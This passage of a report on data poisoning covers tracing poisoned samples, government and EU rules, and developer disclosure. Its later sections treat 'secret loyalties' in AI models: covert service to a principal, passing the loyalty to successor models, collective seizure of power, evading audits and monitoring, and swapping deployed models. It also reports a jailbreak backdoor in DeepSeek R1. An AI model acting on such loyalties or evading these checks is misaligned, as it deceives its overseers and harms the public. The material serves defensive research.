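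Tracing a misclassification back to the poisoned training samples that caused it can work very well on classifiers. In 2022 Shawn Shan and colleagues described a method that starts from one observed misclassification. It groups the training samples by their effect on the model's parameters, then repeatedly rules out groups whose removal would not weaken the attack. Across several attacks on image and malware classifiers, over 98% of the samples it flagged were poisoned, and it found over 96% of the poisoned samples.

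Results for language models are much weaker. At the accuracy of the f-INE test described earlier, a developer with 50,000 instructions would have to examine the 10,000 ranked most influential and would still miss up to 40% of the poisoned ones. At the same rate, a developer with a billion pretraining documents would have to examine 200 million.

Banerjee and Aarne list this search as an open problem, though they consider it easier than finding poison in general, because a developer can list the few worst behaviours and look for the data behind each. The most direct way to confirm that suspected samples cause a behaviour is to retrain without them and see whether it disappears. Retraining is affordable for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining.

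A case from 2025 shows why records of training data matter. According to one report, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories that the model used for training, which let users get past its safety restrictions. If so, this would be one of the few successful attacks outside a laboratory. But DeepSeek's chatbot could also search the web, so it may have found the text that way. DeepSeek has not published its training corpus, so outsiders can't confirm that the text was in the training data or that it caused the behaviour.

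### What governments ask for

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued joint advice, *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers. *AI Data Security* recommends most of the measures described above: hashes, an append-only signed record of changes, and signatures that quantum computers could not forge. If a developer permanently crops or resizes an image, the new version should get its own entry in the record.

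The agencies also say that users can't assume web-scale datasets are clean. They suggest requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poison could truthfully sign this, because the certification covers only known problems. The agencies recommend using only authoritative sources as far as possible, which is more practical for a hospital training on its own records than for a company pretraining on trillions of tokens of web text.

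A broader document, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), followed in March 2026. It covers risks from data, models, software, hardware and outside services. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States worked on it. Like the 2025 advice, it is guidance and not law.

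Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data. It does not set a standard for how much poisoned data a system must withstand. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary asks larger companies to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Such a list could reveal heavy use of a propaganda site, but it would not reveal a few hundred poisoned comments on small websites.

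### What developers disclose

Developers of open models reveal the most about their training data. The sources and filtering tools for Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb are public, which let outsiders look for tarpit pages in FineWeb. Leading commercial developers publish much less. In their 2025 system cards, OpenAI and Anthropic name broad categories of data, such as public web pages and licensed material, and mention filtering, but give no figures for how much deliberate poison the filtering would catch.

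Security is one argument for disclosing little about how training data is filtered. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret so that attackers can't test poison against them in advance. They also want developers to divide the work so that few employees know the whole pipeline, though they acknowledge that this would slow the work and concentrate power in those few people. Graf and colleagues also warn that attackers can study open pipelines, although their own attempt to tune comments to Dolma 3's filters gained little.

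A developer could publish test results for its data filters without revealing how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples in the data to check that the filters still catch them. If the developer published the share caught for several kinds of poison, customers would learn more than from a general statement that the data was filtered, although they would learn little about kinds of poison that the developer had not thought to plant.

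## Poisoning to plant hidden objectives in frontier models

Most of the backdoors described so far produce one fixed behaviour, such as gibberish or a particular command. A more ambitious attacker might want a model that pursues a goal and chooses its own methods. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile government or an executive of the company that built the model. Nobody is publicly known to have deliberately given a deployed frontier model a secret loyalty.

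### From a backdoor to a loyalty

Secret loyalties vary in how widely they activate and in how freely the model chooses its actions, as Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | Fixed action | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed trigger** | Runs one command when it reads a certain string | Works for the principal by any suitable means after it reads a password |
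| **Model judges when to act** | Adds the same flaw to any software it thinks a rival of the principal will use | Looks for ways to help the principal in every task |

Most backdoor research concerns attacks in which a trigger produces a specific bad output. Attacks that have no trigger and no single characteristic bad output are much harder to test for, because testers have nothing specific to look for.

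Banerjee and Aarne think a sophisticated loyalty differs from a simple backdoor mainly in the model's ability, not the method of attack. Poison that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a more capable one an aim to pursue strategically. They judged that current models were not yet capable of this but might be soon. They worry less about general political bias because testers can find it by asking many political questions, although it is hard to remove and people disagree about what counts as neutral.

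A model could also become loyal to someone by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the example of a badly designed reward that leaves a model loyal to the company's chief executive. The closest real case that Kwon and colleagues cite may also be accidental. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this.

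### Who could do it

Anyone can publish text that may end up in pretraining data, but an outsider has little control over whether a company trains on it. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually requires access to the company's systems. Banerjee and Aarne think an insider attack on post-training data would be more likely to work than an outsider's attack on pretraining data, because an insider can study the filters and because companies may vet post-training data less carefully than web text. Outsiders can still influence post-training through feedback that companies collect from users, such as thumbs-up ratings.

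Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and employees and terrorist groups moderately likely ones. States have money, skilled hackers and a record of sabotaging industrial systems, though discovery could bring retaliation. Employees might act for a foreign government or out of a personal grievance. Terrorist groups would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public datasets. An AI system with unintended goals might also tamper with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne expect few attacks from ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware.

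An attacker can also combine inside and outside access. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials, learn how a company filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with poisoned data that will pass the filters. The company's coding agent, trained on this data, adds subtle security flaws to American software, and the company takes nine months to notice.

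In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee worries most about company leaders and governments with agents inside the companies. Senior staff can access the training systems, use internal models that don't refuse requests, and bypass monitoring. Banerjee also expects their jobs to be among the last that AI takes over. An outsider might get a few hundred documents into a training corpus but would have no say in what the company does with the model afterwards.

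An insider may not need poisoned data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) points out that it could be much easier to change an approved model's standing instructions or replace the model with a separately trained one.

### Passing a loyalty to the next model

Forethought expects poisoning to become potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. Before then, a compromised model can do harm only until the company that built it replaces it. Once AI does nearly all the work of building new models, a model secretly loyal to a person or group could tamper with the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty. In Forethought's worst case, every advanced system the company builds ends up with the same loyalty, and together they seize power.

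A password could start the same process. It might activate a hidden loyalty, or it might only switch off the model's refusals, letting an insider use the model to help plant a loyalty in later models. Forethought considers the second kind of password much less worrying but possibly much harder to defend against.

The loyalty has to survive every new generation of models, which gives developers repeated chances to stop it. If each model passes it on with 80% probability, independently of the others, it survives five generations only about a third of the time ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). These repeated chances help only if the loyal models haven't also compromised the systems that check new models.

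Banerjee names two other abilities that could make a loyalty catastrophic: superhuman persuasion, which Banerjee considers speculative, and control of robots or other physical systems, which may take much longer to arrive.

### How close AI is to automating AI research

The most detailed outside study so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the nonprofit evaluator METR published in November 2026. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no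 obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

If AI did half the work of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. Doubling the pace therefore doesn't require AI that can replace a human expert.

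METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR has written that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

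The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug later systems, so human experts are still involved.

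In a post extrapolating Anthropic's internal data, the writer Benjamin Todd finds that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. If the trend continues, AI could reach Forethought's threshold in little more than a year, though none of this shows that it has already done so.

### How much data a loyalty would need

Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with only 250 documents, but planting a hidden loyalty could take far more. A loyal model would have to work out what helps its principal in situations the poisoned documents didn't describe, and judge when acting would reveal its loyalty. Hu and colleagues needed many more than 250 documents even to plant a fixed command in an agent.

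On the other hand, a large model already knows much about governments, public figures, and people who hide their allegiances, so the poison would only have to dispose it to act on that knowledge. Some evidence suggests that narrow training data can have such broad effects. When researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, the models also endorsed violence and said that AI should enslave humans. Banerjee and Aarne cite other work in which a model learned both a trigger and a harmful response by generalising from training data that contained neither.

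Unpredictable generalisation is also a problem for the attacker. Banerjee imagines someone who tries to make Claude subtly favour Kim Jong Un's position on Korean affairs and instead gets a model that supports authoritarian governments in general, which would be easy to notice. Banerjee doubts that this problem will protect anyone for long, partly because the preferences planted by Draganov and colleagues did not spread to other behaviour. But those models had only learned to favour a person or country, which is very different from planning on its behalf.

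Kwon and colleagues state that researchers can already train open-weight models to have proof-of-concept loyalties that audits based only on the models' outputs fail to detect. In January 2026, Forethought guessed that such audits would probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time.

It is doubtful that poisoned web data alone could plant a sophisticated loyalty in a model. Banerjee and Aarne call this unclear, because a loyalty may require more precise changes than an attacker can make indirectly through pretraining data. Later training might also remove the loyalty. Fine-tuning erased most of the brand preferences in the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested, although the command that Hu and colleagues planted survived. Later training might also remove a loyalty planted by an insider, because companies keep training their models after release.

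Nobody has published how many samples a lasting, general loyalty would need. If it took 100 times as many as the simple backdoor, an outsider relying on web comments would have to post roughly 630,000 instead of 6,300, based on Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate. An insider would have to slip 25,000 documents into the training data, which might be easier if nobody tracks what goes in.

### Securing the training process

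Forethought describes three levels of security, which it calls Plans A, B and C.

| | Tamper-proof record of all training data | Audits of the trained model | Protection against swapping the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No |

In January 2026 Forethought suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C. Filtering the training data helps little at that stage, because an attacker can replace the finished model. Forethought considers Plan A the best long-term solution, but expects that companies may get no further than Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. It would therefore devote about 55% of additional research effort to making Plan B work, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C.

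To prevent anyone from swapping the approved model for another, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each deployment and that someone independent confirm that the running model is the approved one. These rules would have to bind executives too, since executives can often override security controls.

Signed records of where data came from help only if someone reviews the data they cover. Forethought suggests extra care with data created partway through training, because an attacker with access to the unfinished model could tailor the data to it. If planting a loyalty takes a lot of data about the principal, filters should catch that data more easily than the data used to plant a simple backdoor. Subliminal learning makes this less certain, since a model can pick up a preference from text that never mentions it.

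Banerjee expects attackers to wait until a company has automated AI researchers and then tell one to plant the hidden loyalty. The attacker would have to explain the task in fairly plain language, so Banerjee suggests monitoring the requests these systems receive. Monitoring requests may be easier than monitoring the work of a highly capable AI, but it won't catch someone who can turn off the logging.

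### Independent checks

Auditors can test whether a model is secretly loyal to particular people. Banerjee counts about 25 people who deserve priority in these tests, mainly senior officials and company leaders, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes technical staff with access to training. An auditor could ask a model for the same advice about one of these people and about a comparable person, then look for consistent differences. This would miss a loyalty that stays inactive until the model reads a password. Interpretability researchers could look inside the model for signs that it gives one person's interests special weight, but these signs may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about that person.

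Models from different companies can also check each other's work. A model that favours its principal should disagree with models that don't, and one attacker is unlikely to compromise every company. Banerjee thinks this check works better against planted goals than against bad goals that develop by accident, because the same mistake could affect all the companies at once. But Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, which would leave no equally capable model to check its models' work.

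Since none of these tests can prove that a model is clean, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend limiting what any model can do on its own and monitoring its reasoning and actions. If the monitor is another AI model, it should come from a different source, because an attacker inside the company could have compromised both models.

### Practising on constructed examples

To find out which defences work, Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build models with known loyalties and test existing detection methods on them. Forethought proposes running this as a contest in which one team plants a hidden behaviour and the other tries to detect or remove it. The teams take turns improving their methods, and the attacking team gets more access each time it fails. If it wins only after seeing how the data filters work, for example, companies have good reason to keep their filters secret.

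Forethought also asks whether defenders can remove a password they don't know. They might plant ten passwords of their own, train the model to ignore them, and check whether the attacker's password has also stopped working. Nobody knows how well this would generalise.

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises on real systems where intelligence agencies test AI companies' security and private firms try to poison frontier models. They also recommend voluntary security standards from NIST, a centre where companies and agencies can share information about threats, and new government research programmes.

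Research on constructed loyalties could also help attackers. Researchers can reduce that risk by publishing how well each defence worked and withholding their training details, though this makes their results harder for other groups to check.
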